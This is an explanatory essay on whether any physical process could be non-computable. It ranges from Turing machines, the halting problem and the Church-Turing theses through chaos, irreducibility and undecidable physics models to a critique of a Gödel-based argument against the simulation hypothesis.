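# Can a physical process be non-computable, and how could anyone tell?

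## What does it mean for a physical process to be non-computable?

A physical process is computable if one finite program, given enough time and memory, can produce its behaviour to any desired precision. It is non-computable if no such program exists. The idea comes from mathematical logic, where Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that some precisely stated problems have no general method of solution. Turing's proof used an abstract machine that has since become the standard definition of a program. Since the 1960s, physicists and philosophers have asked whether the same limit applies to physical processes. Nobody has found a process that exceeds it. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" of such a process in the actual universe, but that it would still be premature to declare one impossible.

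A calculation that eventually ends is computable no matter how many resources it needs, even if it would take longer than the age of the universe.

### Programs and Turing machines

A program is a finite list of instructions in some fixed language. In *Computability and Physical Theories*, first published in 1986, the physicists Geroch and Hartle (2018) require only that the language have instructions to read an input, print a string of characters and halt. They allow the computer unlimited memory but require every memory location to start out blank, since otherwise the answer to a problem could be stored there from the beginning.

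A Turing machine is a minimal model of computation. It has an endless tape divided into cells, each holding one of finitely many symbols, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of finitely many internal states. A fixed table uses the current state and symbol to determine which symbol the head writes, which way it moves, what the next state is and whether the machine stops. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can imitate any other Turing machine by reading a description of it from the tape.

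The choice of programming language doesn't affect which problems a program can solve. A programmer can write a Basic program that imitates Pascal, or the reverse, so any problem that can be solved in one language can be solved in the other. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, point out that two models drawn from physics, idealised colliding billiard balls and quantum circuits, also compute exactly what Turing machines compute, although quantum circuits probably do some of it much faster.

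A function on the whole numbers is computable if a single program can read any number n, print the function's value at n, and halt. The same program must work for every n. For example, whether n is prime is a computable function of n.

A counting argument shows that most functions on the whole numbers are non-computable. Programs are finite strings of characters, so they can be put in a list. Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that no such list can hold all the real numbers, and the same reasoning applies to functions on the whole numbers, so there are more functions than programs. The argument doesn't identify a specific non-computable function, but the halting problem provides one.

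### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever on that input. Suppose a program X could solve it. X would read two strings, the text of a program P and an input S, and after a finite time it would always correctly print "halts" or "does not halt".

Another program, D, can use X as a component. D reads a single string S and runs X with S as both the program text and the input, so X prints whether the program with text S halts when it reads its own text. D then loops forever if X prints "halts" and stops if X prints "does not halt".

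When D is given its own text as input, it either stops or runs forever. If it stops, X must have printed "does not halt" about this very run, and if it runs forever, X must have printed "halts". X is wrong in both cases. D is only X with a few extra lines, so if a program that always answered correctly existed, D could be built from it and would make it give a wrong answer. Therefore no such program exists.

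Logicians call this a diagonal argument. Picture a table that lists all programs down the side and their texts along the top, where each cell shows whether that program halts on that text. D does the opposite of every entry on the diagonal, so its behaviour matches no row, but D is a program and should have a row. People usually credit Turing with the result, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) traces the problem in this form to the logician Martin Davis in the early 1950s.

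One half of the halting problem is easy, because running a program for long enough will confirm that it halts, if it does. If it never halts, no amount of waiting will show that it won't halt later. A family of questions is semi-decidable when a finite search can confirm every yes answer in this way but may never confirm a no.

The theorem also allows many particular cases to be decided. Geroch and Hartle imagine an employee who is given one program after another and must decide whether each will halt. The early cases are simple. Then one takes a month and a new idea. That idea also settles the next few cases, until one requires another new idea. The employee might be able to decide every case, but would keep needing new ideas to do it.

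An oracle is an imagined device that returns correct answers to a non-computable family of questions, such as the halting problem. Geroch and Hartle describe one made by adding to the programming language Fortran an instruction to repeat something "for I = 1 to ∞" and then carry on with the next line. A program in this "super-Fortran" can settle whether any ordinary Fortran program halts by checking whether it has halted after one step, after two steps, and so on through every step. But no super-Fortran program can settle the same question for all super-Fortran programs, because the diagonal argument applies unchanged. Similarly, ordinary Fortran can solve the halting problem for a language whose programs cannot branch, by looking for a "halt" instruction in the text. An oracle therefore makes more questions decidable, but not all of them. A non-computable process in nature would be one that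 ordinary programs cannot compute, and there might be further questions that could not be settled even with its help.

### Why one question is never enough

Fermat's conjecture holds that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number of 3 or more. The conjecture was still open when Geroch and Hartle wrote, but there was already a program that would print "true" if it was true and "false" if it was false. One two-line program prints "true" and halts, another prints "false" and halts, and one of the two had to be right. Mathematicians could tell which one after Andrew Wiles proved the conjecture in the 1990s.

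Computability requires only that a correct program exist, whether or not anyone can find it. Every single yes-or-no question is therefore computable, however difficult, and so is every finite list of them. A hundred such questions have 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, and for each set there is a program that prints it, so one of those programs prints the correct answers. This seems like cheating, and it is natural to require that someone know which program is correct, but Geroch and Hartle remark that such a requirement is hard to make precise.

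The situation is different when one program must answer infinitely many questions, by reading any n from 3 upwards and printing whether the equation has a solution for that n. The program can't just try combinations of x, y and z one after another, because for an n with no solution the search never stops. In 1986 it was unclear whether any program would work. If the conjecture was true, a program that always prints "no" would work. If it failed for only finitely many n, a program with a table of the exceptions would work. The problem could be non-computable only if there were infinitely many exceptions, in a pattern that no program could reproduce.

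The table trick works for any two endless sequences that differ in only finitely many places. A program that produces one can be made to produce the other by adding a table of corrections, which fits inside the program because it is finite. Either both sequences are computable, then, or neither is. Replacing the first billion entries of a non-computable sequence with zeros leaves it non-computable, and putting a finite run of unusual entries at the start of a computable sequence leaves it computable.

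The result of any one measurement is computable, and so is the complete record of every experiment ever performed, because each is finite. Calling a process non-computable is therefore a claim about infinitely many questions one could ask about it: its state after n seconds for every n, its response to the nth setting of a dial, or the nth digit of some quantity it fixes. Observers only ever get finitely many of the answers, which raises separate difficulties about evidence. Because the claim concerns what the process would go on to do, it is more a claim about laws than about history. If the universe contained only finitely many distinguishable events, a finite table could reproduce its whole history, whatever its laws were.

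### Numbers with endless digits

Physical theories mostly use real numbers, so the definition of computability must cover them too. A real number w is computable if a single program can take any positive fraction ε, print a fraction within ε of w, and halt. The number π is computable because a program can add up terms of a known series until it reaches the requested precision. All fractions are computable too, as is nearly any number a person could think of offhand.

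The definition again requires one program that works for every precision, because for any single precision a trivial program can print a good enough fraction and halt. In *Essays*, a short guide to his own papers, Hartle (2018) describes non-computable numbers as those that "no one computer program" can approximate to whatever accuracy a user specifies.

Numbers and families of yes-or-no questions are interchangeable, because one can write the answers as digits, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Geroch and Hartle use this to turn the halting problem into a definite number, K, which no program can approximate to arbitrary precision.

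Whether a number is computable depends on the number, not on how someone describes it. In 1986, a mathematician could reasonably have wondered whether any program computed the number whose digits record, for n = 3, 4, 5 and so on, whether Fermat's equation has a solution in positive integers. That number is zero, because the equation has no such solution for any of these n. Not knowing how to calculate a quantity is therefore weak evidence that it is non-computable, including when a physical theory defines the quantity in a roundabout way.

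### What comes from the laws and what someone put in

If distances take values on a continuum, almost all of them are non-computable, because any stretch of the number line contains uncountably many numbers and only countably many are computable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* concludes that a value picked at random is computable with probability zero. A pebble thrown onto a table would therefore almost certainly come to rest at a non-computable distance from the edge. This follows from the continuum alone and reveals nothing about how pebbles behave. If the question about nature is to be worth asking, the non-computability has to be intrinsic to the process, meaning that it comes from how the process works rather than from its initial state.

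Geroch and Hartle call a number w measurable if there is a finite set of instructions for an experiment that a technician, given plenty of unprepared raw materials and an allowed error ε, can follow to get a fraction within ε of w. They modeled this definition on the one for computable numbers, with the technician in place of the computer, the instructions in place of the program, and the unprepared materials in place of the blank memory.

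The number π is measurable. The instructions tell the technician to turn a metal disk on a lathe, measure its circumference and diameter, and divide. A smaller error tolerance ε requires a rounder disk and more careful measurement. The lathe is allowed because the technician could build one from scratch. But the ratio of the lengths of two metal rods supplied to the technician does not count as measurable merely because the technician can measure them. Calibrated rods are not unprepared materials. Whoever cut them could have chosen any ratio, so if such rods were allowed, every number would be measurable.

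The ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's is measurable in this sense, but the ratio of the Earth's mass to the Moon's is not, because the Earth and the Moon are particular objects with a particular past. The choice of units also matters. Defining a second as a fraction of the solar day brings a prepared object, the rotating Earth, into the experiment, whereas defining it by the vibrations of caesium atoms does not. The instructions also must not contain the answer. A technician cannot follow an instruction to wait until a projectile has slowed to a fraction K of its initial speed, since no procedure would give the value of K.

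A process is intrinsically non-computable if a technician following finite instructions, using unprepared materials and only computable inputs, can get from it a number or an endless family of answers that no program gives. Every computable number is measurable, because the technician can follow instructions to build a computer and run the right program. Whether every measurable number is computable remains an open question.

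The definition depends on theory more than it first appears to. Experiments alone could never show that a number is measurable, because one would have to repeat the experiment endlessly with smaller and smaller errors, and only a theory can guarantee that the results would converge. For the disk, that theory assumes perfectly continuous solids in Euclidean space. Real metal consists of atoms, so beyond a certain precision a real disk has no exact circumference to measure. Geroch and Hartle accept this, and treat "w is measurable" as primarily a statement about a theory, and about the world only to the extent that the theory is correct.

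Geroch and Hartle's treatment of the constants of nature is harder to accept without reservation. According to quantum electrodynamics, the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, is measurable, but the theory does not predict its value. Geroch and Hartle conclude that no number has been mathematically specified, so it is meaningless to ask whether it is computable. This seems right about the theory, but someone who believes the constant has an exact value in nature will reply that this value is either computable or not, whether or not any theory specifies it. On that view, a constant that had non-computable digits and could be measured to any precision would be a clear case of non-computability in the laws themselves.

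Pérez Castillo (2026), in *Experiments, Computability, and the Existence of Physical Functions*, stays closer to laboratory practice by treating an experiment as a fixed protocol, run under fixed conditions, that takes a finitely described sample and returns a finite report. The protocol includes rules for when to stop and how to report the result. Its reports can be said to measure a real number only if it also has a refinement rule, which translates each requested accuracy into settings, such as a longer measuring time or tighter temperature control, and guarantees that the resulting report is that accurate. Many laboratory error bars don't guarantee this for an individual run because they summarise a statistical spread, so a measurable number in this strict sense is an idealisation of what laboratories do. Pérez Castillo then assumes, as an explicit premise, that for every reproducible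 protocol some Turing machine returns the same reports. He grants that an experiment that systematically produced reports no program could match would refute this premise.

### One name for several theses

That premise is a limited relative of the Church-Turing thesis, a name that now covers several claims of very different strength.

The original thesis is about human computers, which in 1936 meant clerks who calculated by rote. It holds that a Turing machine can compute whatever such a clerk could compute with pencil and paper, exact instructions, unlimited time and no ingenuity. Turing argued for it from five assumptions about the clerk. The clerk's next step depends only on the symbols in view and the clerk's state of mind. The clerk can take in only so many symbols at once, shift attention only so far and alter one symbol at a time, and has finitely many states of mind. If so, a Turing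 machine can copy each step. Several quite different definitions of computability, proposed independently in the 1930s, turned out to pick out the same functions, which also supports the thesis. Nobody has found a counterexample, and few logicians doubt the thesis.

But the original thesis does not limit what physical systems can do. Robin Gandy, Turing's former student, noticed that the argument for it depends at crucial points on the calculator being human. A machine with many parts working at once, for example, need not write one symbol at a time. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, went further and argued that there is no a priori reason for physical laws to conform to the limits of algorithms. In his view, even addition is computable in practice only because the laws of physics happen to permit objects that add.

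The modest physical thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical device can compute. Piccinini (2011) defends it in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis* and explains "compute" in terms of what a finite observer could use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the conditions. The user must be able to set the input and read the output without error, and to repeat the run. The rule connecting input to output must be one that can be stated without mentioning the device. Someone must be able to build the device, and it must not break down before it finishes. Gandy had argued in 1980 for a version restricted to machines made of discrete parts, with a lower limit on the size of the parts and an upper limit on the speed of signals. He did not claim to cover continuous, analogue machines, and Copeland and Shagrir have since described discrete machines that also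 fall outside his assumptions, at least in theory.

The bold physical thesis covers every physical process, whether or not anyone can use it. In 1985 Stephen Wolfram proposed that universal computers can simulate any physical system, and Deutsch proposed his own principle the same year. Deutsch's version requires perfect simulation by a universal machine that operates by finite means. A Turing machine cannot meet that standard if classical physics is true, because a classical system has a continuum of possible states and a Turing machine has only countably many possible inputs. Deutsch therefore designed a universal quantum computer, which he argued could meet the standard. It computes the same functions on whole numbers as a Turing machine, so his proposal changes what counts as a simulation but not which functions are computable. In Copeland and Shagrir's version, which does not require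 perfect simulation, a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy.

They also distinguish a still stronger claim, that a Turing machine can calculate the answer to every question about a system's physical behaviour. A process can be computable even if some questions about it are not. For example, a program can reproduce each step of a Turing machine, but no program can determine in general whether a Turing machine will ever stop. People who say that physics contains something "undecidable" may mean only that some questions about a computable process are undecidable in this way.

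Deutsch regards the bold thesis as an empirical principle like the third law of thermodynamics, which forbids cooling anything to absolute zero. No thermometer of finite accuracy can distinguish absolute zero from a temperature very slightly above it, and no experiment can show that every one of infinitely many programs fails to match a system. Physicists test such principles indirectly, by testing theories that obey or violate them. Borsten and Kim assign a separate thesis to each physical theory, true for some theories and perhaps false for others. If a theory is false of the actual world, a non-computable solution in it doesn't show whether any actual process is non-computable. Wolpert and Korbel (2025) report in *What does it mean for a system to compute?* that nobody knows which of the physical theses, if any, is correct for the actual universe.

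Piccinini has a different objection to the bold thesis, which is that it is the wrong claim to compare with Turing's because a process could refute it without having anything to do with computing. If radioactive decay is truly random, an endless record of Geiger counter clicks is non-computable with probability one, but nobody could use it to answer a question of their choosing. This is a fair objection to calling the bold thesis a thesis about computation, but we can still ask whether it is true.

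Whether a physical process can be non-computable is a question about the bold thesis, in the version that requires any specified accuracy, with the rule about unprepared materials to exclude the pebble and the rods. The modest thesis becomes relevant when someone proposes to use such a process for computation, which is called hypercomputation. The bold thesis implies the modest one, so a working hypercomputer would refute both, while a non-computable process that nobody could control would refute only the bold one. Deutsch thought the gap between them was small, because if a system's dynamics depended on a non-computable function, one could in principle use the system to compute that function. This is plausible if the process follows a fixed rule and an experimenter can choose the input and read the result. It fails for a random process, which has no input to choose and gives a different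 answer when run again.

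## How unpredictable can a computable process be?

A process can follow a short program and still be extremely hard to predict. An observer may be unable to measure its starting state precisely enough, may find no method faster than simulating it step by step, or may be unable to work out the program from its output. For some processes, a program can give the state at any chosen moment, but no program can answer every question about what they will eventually do. People have taken all these difficulties for signs of non-computability. In 2025, four physicists argued partly from such cases that no algorithm could generate the universe.

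### Chaos

A system is chaotic when small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so that two almost identical starts soon lead to unrelated behaviour. A standard example is the doubling map, which takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops the whole-number part, and repeats this with the result.

Starting from 0.3, the map gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, then repeats those four values forever. Starting from 0.301, it gives 0.602, 0.204, 0.408, 0.816, 0.632, 0.264, 0.528 and 0.056. The two sequences begin 0.001 apart, and the distance doubles at each of the first seven steps. At the eighth step, one is at 0.8 and the other at 0.056.

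The reason is clear in binary, where the digits after the point stand for halves, quarters, eighths and so on, and 0.3 is written 0.0100110011…. Doubling a binary number moves every digit one place to the left, as multiplying by ten does in decimal, and dropping the whole part deletes the digit that has crossed the point. After n steps, the first n digits of the starting number are gone and digit n + 1 comes first. That digit determines whether the number is in the lower or upper half of the interval, so predicting each further step requires one more binary digit of the starting number. Predicting the correct half after 100 steps takes 101 digits, which means knowing the starting number to within about 4 × 10⁻³¹. Measuring it a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about ten steps.

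Ordinary computers run into this problem quickly. Standard double-precision arithmetic stores 0.3 as a binary fraction with 54 digits after the point, and each doubling discards one of them. After 54 steps the computer prints only 0, while the true sequence is still cycling through its four values. The arithmetic causes this error, since a program that stores 0.3 as the fraction 3/10 makes none.

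The doubling map is therefore computable. If the starting number is computable, a program can find the state after n steps to k binary digits by computing the first n + k digits of the starting number and discarding the first n. If the starting number is non-computable, so is the sequence of later states, but the map only reveals digits that the starting number already contained. The same is true of the pebble that comes to rest at a non-computable distance from the edge of a table.

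Many long-run predictions are also still possible in a chaotic system. For almost every starting number, the doubling map spends half its time in each half of the interval, and one can know this without measuring the starting number.

### Processes without shortcuts

We can use a formula to calculate the position of an ideal pendulum at any time t without simulating the swings in between. In 1985 Wolfram argued that many physical systems allow no such shortcut, so that finding their state after n steps takes about as much work as simulating all n steps. He called such systems computationally irreducible. They are computable by definition, because the step-by-step simulation is a program that gives the right answer.

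Wolfram's main examples are one-dimensional cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that all update together. Each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule sets the middle cell's next colour to black or white for each one, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255.

A process that has a shortcut can easily be mistaken for an irreducible one. Under Rule 90, for example, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. From a random starting row, the rule produces patterns that look random throughout, and Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, lists it in a class of rules for which Wolfram claimed that no shortcut exists. But after 1,024 steps, a cell is black if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was black at the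 start, so one comparison per cell replaces 1,024 rounds of updating. The same shortcut works for any number of steps that is a power of two.

Rule 30 is harder to predict. A cell takes its left neighbour's colour if the cell itself and its right neighbour are both white, and the opposite colour otherwise. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011) reported in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* that nobody knew how to compute an arbitrary cell without running the whole system. They point out that Wolfram left it unclear whether irreducibility means that no shortcut exists or only that nobody has found one, and they prefer the second reading. On that reading, whether a system counts as irreducible depends partly on what mathematicians have discovered so far.

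Mathematicians can nevertheless prove that some computable problems have no fast solution. Michael Rabin in 1960, and Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in 1965, proved results of this kind by adding a time limit to the diagonal argument for the halting problem. For example, a program D can read a number n and run the nth program on the input n for at most 2ⁿ steps. If that program answers yes or no in time, D gives the opposite answer, and otherwise D answers no. D always finishes because it stops every run at the limit. But any program that gives the same answers as D must exceed the limit when given its own number, since otherwise D would give the opposite answer. Adding useless lines to a program produces infinitely many copies of it with different numbers, so it must exceed the limit infinitely often. The same argument works for any computable time limit, however fast it grows, so there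 is no ceiling on how long it can take to predict a computable process.

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility implies less about prediction than Wolfram and some philosophers have supposed. He finds no precise definition of it in Wolfram's work and considers several candidates. If irreducibility means that the halting problem applies to a system, then no single program can predict every case, but many different programs might each predict a broad range of cases. If it means that no other method scales better as n grows, another method may still be faster for a particular n. He gives the example of counting bacteria that divide once per generation. Adding the new bacteria one at a time takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions over n generations, while doubling the total takes n operations. But if he pads the doubling method with enough extra steps, adding one at a time is faster until n = 10.

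He also considers problems that seem to have no fast exact solution, such as finding the shortest round trip through n towns. He cites an estimate that a computer using every atom in the universe as a processor would need 10⁶² centuries for 100 towns. This estimate assumes the computer checks routes one by one, so it is misleading about how hard the problem is. Better programs have found provably shortest trips through tens of thousands of towns, and for larger numbers, fast programs find trips that are nearly as short as possible.

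Giving up some detail can also make an irreducible system predictable. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld merged neighbouring cells of an automaton into larger blocks and looked for a simple rule that the blocks follow. They found one even for Rule 110. Wolpert and Korbel recount that Matthew Cook proved this rule can run any program when the row is infinite. Tabatabaei Ghomi notes that a blurred version of Rule 110 can follow Rule 0. The resulting prediction is correct but not very informative, because under Rule 0 every cell turns white at the first step and stays white. Zenil and colleagues add that the method seems to reveal little about Rule 30, where it may predict only a few steps ahead.

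Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility rules out prediction only if a prediction must cover every case, extend into the infinite future, or be perfectly precise. No scientific prediction meets those standards. Meteorologists score forecasts by how closely the probabilities they gave matched what happened, and an imperfect forecast can still be useful. This seems a good reply to anyone who infers from irreducibility that a system is unpredictable in general. It is less helpful where an approximate answer is worthless, as when someone is trying to guess the key to a cipher.

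### Sequences that look random

In 1933 David Champernowne studied the number 0.123456789101112…, which consists of the whole numbers written one after another. A program can produce it just by counting upwards and printing each number. Champernowne proved that, in the long run, every block of digits appears in it as often as in a random sequence. Each digit makes up a tenth of the sequence, each pair of digits a hundredth of the pairs, and so on for longer blocks.

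The frequencies approach these limits slowly. When the counting reaches 999,999, the sequence has 5,888,889 digits. Each digit from 1 to 9 makes up 10.2% of them, but 0 makes up only 8.3%, because no whole number begins with a 0. A statistician who tested this stretch would conclude that it was not random, and most people would notice the counting. But Champernowne's sequence passes every test of limiting frequency, so such tests can't detect non-computability.

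Ciphers produce output that is much harder to predict. ChaCha20, which protects a lot of internet traffic, expands a secret key of 256 binary digits into a very long stream that passes the usual statistical tests. Anyone with the key can reproduce the stream exactly, but a key with one wrong digit gives a stream that looks unrelated. Someone without the key could in principle try all 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible keys and compare the results with the stream. Nobody will ever finish this search, but it is finite, so finding the key is a computable task.

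A statistical test checks for one kind of regularity, and a short program can produce output that lacks it. The cipher's stream is still very far from algorithmically random, because a few pages of code and a 256-digit key describe millions of digits. A sequence can therefore look random and still have a short program, and failing to find the program mainly shows that it is well hidden.

### Computable steps, undecidable outcomes

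The natural questions about the examples so far concern a system's state at a particular time or place, and a program can answer all of them. For some computable systems, there are also questions about the system's whole future that no program can answer in every case.

John Conway's Game of Life runs on an endless grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A few lines of code can run any finite starting pattern for any number of steps, but no program can determine for every such pattern whether it will ever die out. The question is only semi-decidable, because running a pattern can confirm that it dies out but not that it survives forever.

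No program can predict the fate of every pattern in the Game of Life, because people can build computers inside it. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Streams of gliders can carry signals and their collisions can act as logic gates, so a large enough pattern can imitate any Turing machine. The builder can also make the whole pattern destroy itself if the machine halts. A program that could predict the fate of every pattern would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

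*Undecidability in Physics* (Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues, 2024) describes translating programs into physical systems as the main route to undecidability results in physics. A mathematician finds a way to translate programs into starting states or settings of a system, so that the system's behaviour follows the program's run. The translation must be computable, since otherwise it could itself encode which programs halt. The mathematician then picks an event that happens in the system exactly when the program halts, so no program can predict that event in every case. Some proofs use the same logic but embed another structure with known undecidable properties, such as a set of tiles that may or may not cover the plane.

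A system with only a few moving parts can simulate a Turing machine, even though the machine's tape is endless. Cristopher Moore showed how in 1990 by storing the tape in the digits of numbers. If the tape contains only 0s and 1s, the binary digits of x can record the cells to the left of the head, starting with the nearest, and the digits of y can record the cell under the head and those to its right. When the head moves one cell to the right, the first digit of y becomes the first digit of x. This doubles y and drops the whole part, as in the doubling map, and it halves x and adds ½ if the transferred digit was 1. Writing a symbol changes the first digit of y. Moore proved that a single particle moving in a suitable three-dimensional field of force can carry out the equivalent of these operations.

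In such a system, no program can determine for every starting point whether the particle will ever enter a certain region. Moore called this unpredictability qualitatively stronger than that of chaos, because it remains even for someone who knows the starting point exactly. In 1953 Henry Rice extended Turing's result by proving that, for any property of input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no program can determine for every program whether it has that property. Similarly, Moore found that almost any question about the long-term motion of his systems is undecidable. Unlike the doubling map, these systems do not in general have simple long-run averages.

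Mathematicians have since found the same behaviour in models closer to ordinary physics. In 2021 Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas constructed a steady flow of a frictionless fluid in which no program can determine, for every starting point, whether a particle carried by the flow will reach a given region. In *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (2025), Miranda, Peralta-Salas and two colleagues constructed steady flows of a viscous fluid that can run any program. Both results concern curved three-dimensional spaces whose geometry was chosen for the construction, so they don't show that water in an ordinary tank could do the same. Miranda and Isaac Ramos proved a similar result for two-dimensional billiards in *Classical billiards can compute* (2025). Their construction uses a single ball bouncing off fixed walls, while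 earlier billiard computers relied on collisions between many balls.

The best-known quantum example concerns the spectral gap, the difference between the lowest energy a material can have and the next lowest. Physicists model a material as a lattice of particles that interact with their neighbours, and ask what happens as the lattice grows without limit. The material is gapped if the difference stays above some fixed positive value, and gapless if there is a continuous range of energies directly above the lowest one. Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap (short version)* (2015) that no program can distinguish gapped from gapless materials for all interactions on a two-dimensional lattice. They designed interactions for which the lowest-energy state encodes the run of a Turing machine, with larger lattices leaving room for longer runs.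 Halting changes the energy, so whether the material has a gap depends on whether the machine ever halts.

Their proof used tilings that never repeat, which are impossible in one dimension. Physicists also had reasons to expect chains of particles to be simpler. But Johannes Bausch, Cubitt, Angelo Lucia and Perez-Garcia proved in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) that the problem is undecidable for chains too. Some of their chains have a constant gap at every length up to an enormous threshold and become gapless beyond it. No computable function of the chain's description always gives an upper bound on the threshold. *Undecidability of the spectral gap in rotationally symmetric Hamiltonians* (2024) extends the result to interactions with rotational symmetry, which many realistic models have and the earlier constructions lacked.

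None of this makes the behaviour of any finite piece of material non-computable. For a finite lattice with computable interactions, the energies are the eigenvalues of a finite matrix, which a program can calculate to any precision. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues observe that an undecidable problem always involves something infinite, such as infinitely many cases, infinitely many particles or infinite precision. They regard undecidability as a property of the mathematical model, not of the physical system. Measuring the gap of a real sample doesn't answer the question about the infinite lattice, because the sample is finite. The undecidability can still affect finite samples, as it does in the chains that suddenly change character at a huge length, but this behaviour is computable.

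### What noise does

Moore's particle stores distant parts of the tape in fine details of its position. The nth cell from the head corresponds to the nth binary digit of that position, so a disturbance of one part in a million wipes out everything beyond about the twentieth cell. A real particle is always being disturbed, which suggests that it could not run a long computation this way.

Mark Braverman, Alexander Grigo and Cristóbal Rojas turned this observation into a theorem in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (2012). They studied the long-run statistics of a system, meaning the fraction of time it spends in each region. For some simple noiseless systems, these fractions are non-computable even though each step is computable. Adding a small random disturbance to every step makes the fractions computable, and under further conditions a program can calculate them quickly.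 Noise makes the next few steps harder to predict, but it also erases the fine details that the undecidability depends on.

The theorem applies to systems confined to a bounded region, where an endless tape has to be stored in ever finer digits of the system's state. A system that spreads its memory over unlimited space can protect that memory from noise by storing information redundantly. Péter Gács constructed a one-dimensional cellular automaton that can carry out arbitrary computations reliably even when every cell has a small chance of error at every step. So noise removes the undecidability from systems like Moore's but not from every model, and some questions about the distant future of an infinite noisy system may remain undecidable.

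The physicist Charles Bennett remarked that undecidability, unlike chaos, had not appeared in a simple, uncontrived physical setting. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues think the situation has improved, since researchers have now proved many central problems of physics undecidable. Those problems are uncontrived, but the systems used in the proofs are still elaborate because researchers had to design them to contain a computer.

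### Does Gödel's theorem make the universe non-algorithmic?

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms that can express basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some true arithmetical statements unprovable. Undecidable problems provide examples. If sound axioms could prove or refute every statement of the form "this program never halts", a program could solve the halting problem by searching through all possible proofs until it settled each case. No program can solve the halting problem, so some of these statements must be true but unprovable.

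Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, apply Gödel's theorem to the universe. They expect that space and time are not fundamental and that a deeper theory of quantum gravity will explain how they arise. They represent this theory as a formal system with a language for physical statements, a list of axioms and mechanical rules of inference. The system must have finitely many axioms, be able to express arithmetic, be consistent, and account for all physical phenomena. Gödel's theorem then implies that some true statements in the system's language can't be proved within it, and his second theorem implies that the system can't prove its own consistency. A theorem of Alfred Tarski implies that it can't define truth for its own statements. The paper also uses a result of Gregory Chaitin's about the limits of proof for statements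 of high complexity.

Faizal and colleagues hold that the unprovable truths include physical facts, such as the exact microscopic states of particular black holes. To capture these facts, they add to the theory an "external truth predicate", a list of true statements that no program can generate. They call the result a Meta-Theory of Everything and claim that nature realises it. They conclude that the universe cannot be a simulation, because any simulation would have to run on an algorithm, which could reproduce only the provable truths. Faizal's university announced the paper under the headline *UBCO study debunks the idea that the universe is a computer simulation* (2025).

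The main problem with the argument from Gödel's theorem is that a program can run a process without proving every truth about it. Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, illustrates this with the Game of Life. Some patterns never die out although a given set of axioms cannot prove it, but a computer can still calculate each next step without a proof. If the argument were valid, it would also show that no computer can run the Game of Life.

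Unprovability also affects only certain kinds of statement. If a cell is alive at step 1,000, even quite weak axioms of arithmetic can prove it, because the record of the first 1,000 steps amounts to a proof. The same axioms can prove every true statement about a particular cell at a particular step, and every true statement that something eventually happens. Among the simple truths about the run, only those about all steps at once, such as "this pattern never dies out", can be unprovable. A simulation that computes every cell correctly at every step doesn't need to prove these truths to reproduce them, so it leaves nothing out.

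Other steps of the argument are also weak. Gödel's unprovable statements are about numbers and proofs, and Faizal and colleagues don't derive any connection between these and the microscopic state of a black hole. They also misstate Chaitin's theorem. Chaitin proved that a formal system can't establish, for any particular string, that its complexity exceeds a certain bound. Faizal and colleagues take the theorem to imply that every statement above a certain complexity is undecidable in the system. This is false, because if n is an enormous number with no short description, the statement "n = n" is just as complex as n but is easy to prove.

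Their strongest appeal to physics is to results like the spectral gap theorem. They write that an experiment or exact model may realise a property whose truth value no algorithm can determine, and that this would be concrete evidence for the truth predicate. But a single yes-or-no question, such as Fermat's conjecture, is always computable. Only an infinite family of properties can be undecidable, and the families in these theorems involve infinite lattices or infinite times that no experiment reaches. Wolpert (2024) makes the same point about measurement in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, noting that the properties of physical systems that would take the power of a universal Turing machine to determine are not experimentally measurable, so they do not contradict the physical Church-Turing thesis.

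Wolpert's results bear directly on the conclusion of Faizal and colleagues, though he was not replying to them. He assumes a universe that a Turing machine can simulate, and uses Rice's theorem to prove that many questions about such simulations are undecidable. He also proves that such a universe could simulate itself if it contained a universal computer. A universe can therefore be simulated completely even if some questions about the simulation are undecidable. Wolpert explicitly leaves open whether the actual universe is computable.

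Faizal and colleagues have defended their argument, though not against this objection. Khan (2026), in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, supported them but asked them to clarify that the "non-algorithmic understanding" in their theory belongs to nature and not to human minds. The request made sense because the original paper drew on John Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that human mathematicians can recognise truths no program can prove. A common objection to Lucas and Penrose is that human reasoning may be inconsistent, in which case Gödel's theorem does not apply to it. In a published reply to Khan, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2026) answer that their claim is about reality, that reality cannot be inconsistent, and that unprovable truths are "actualized in nature" just as solutions of Einstein's equations are.

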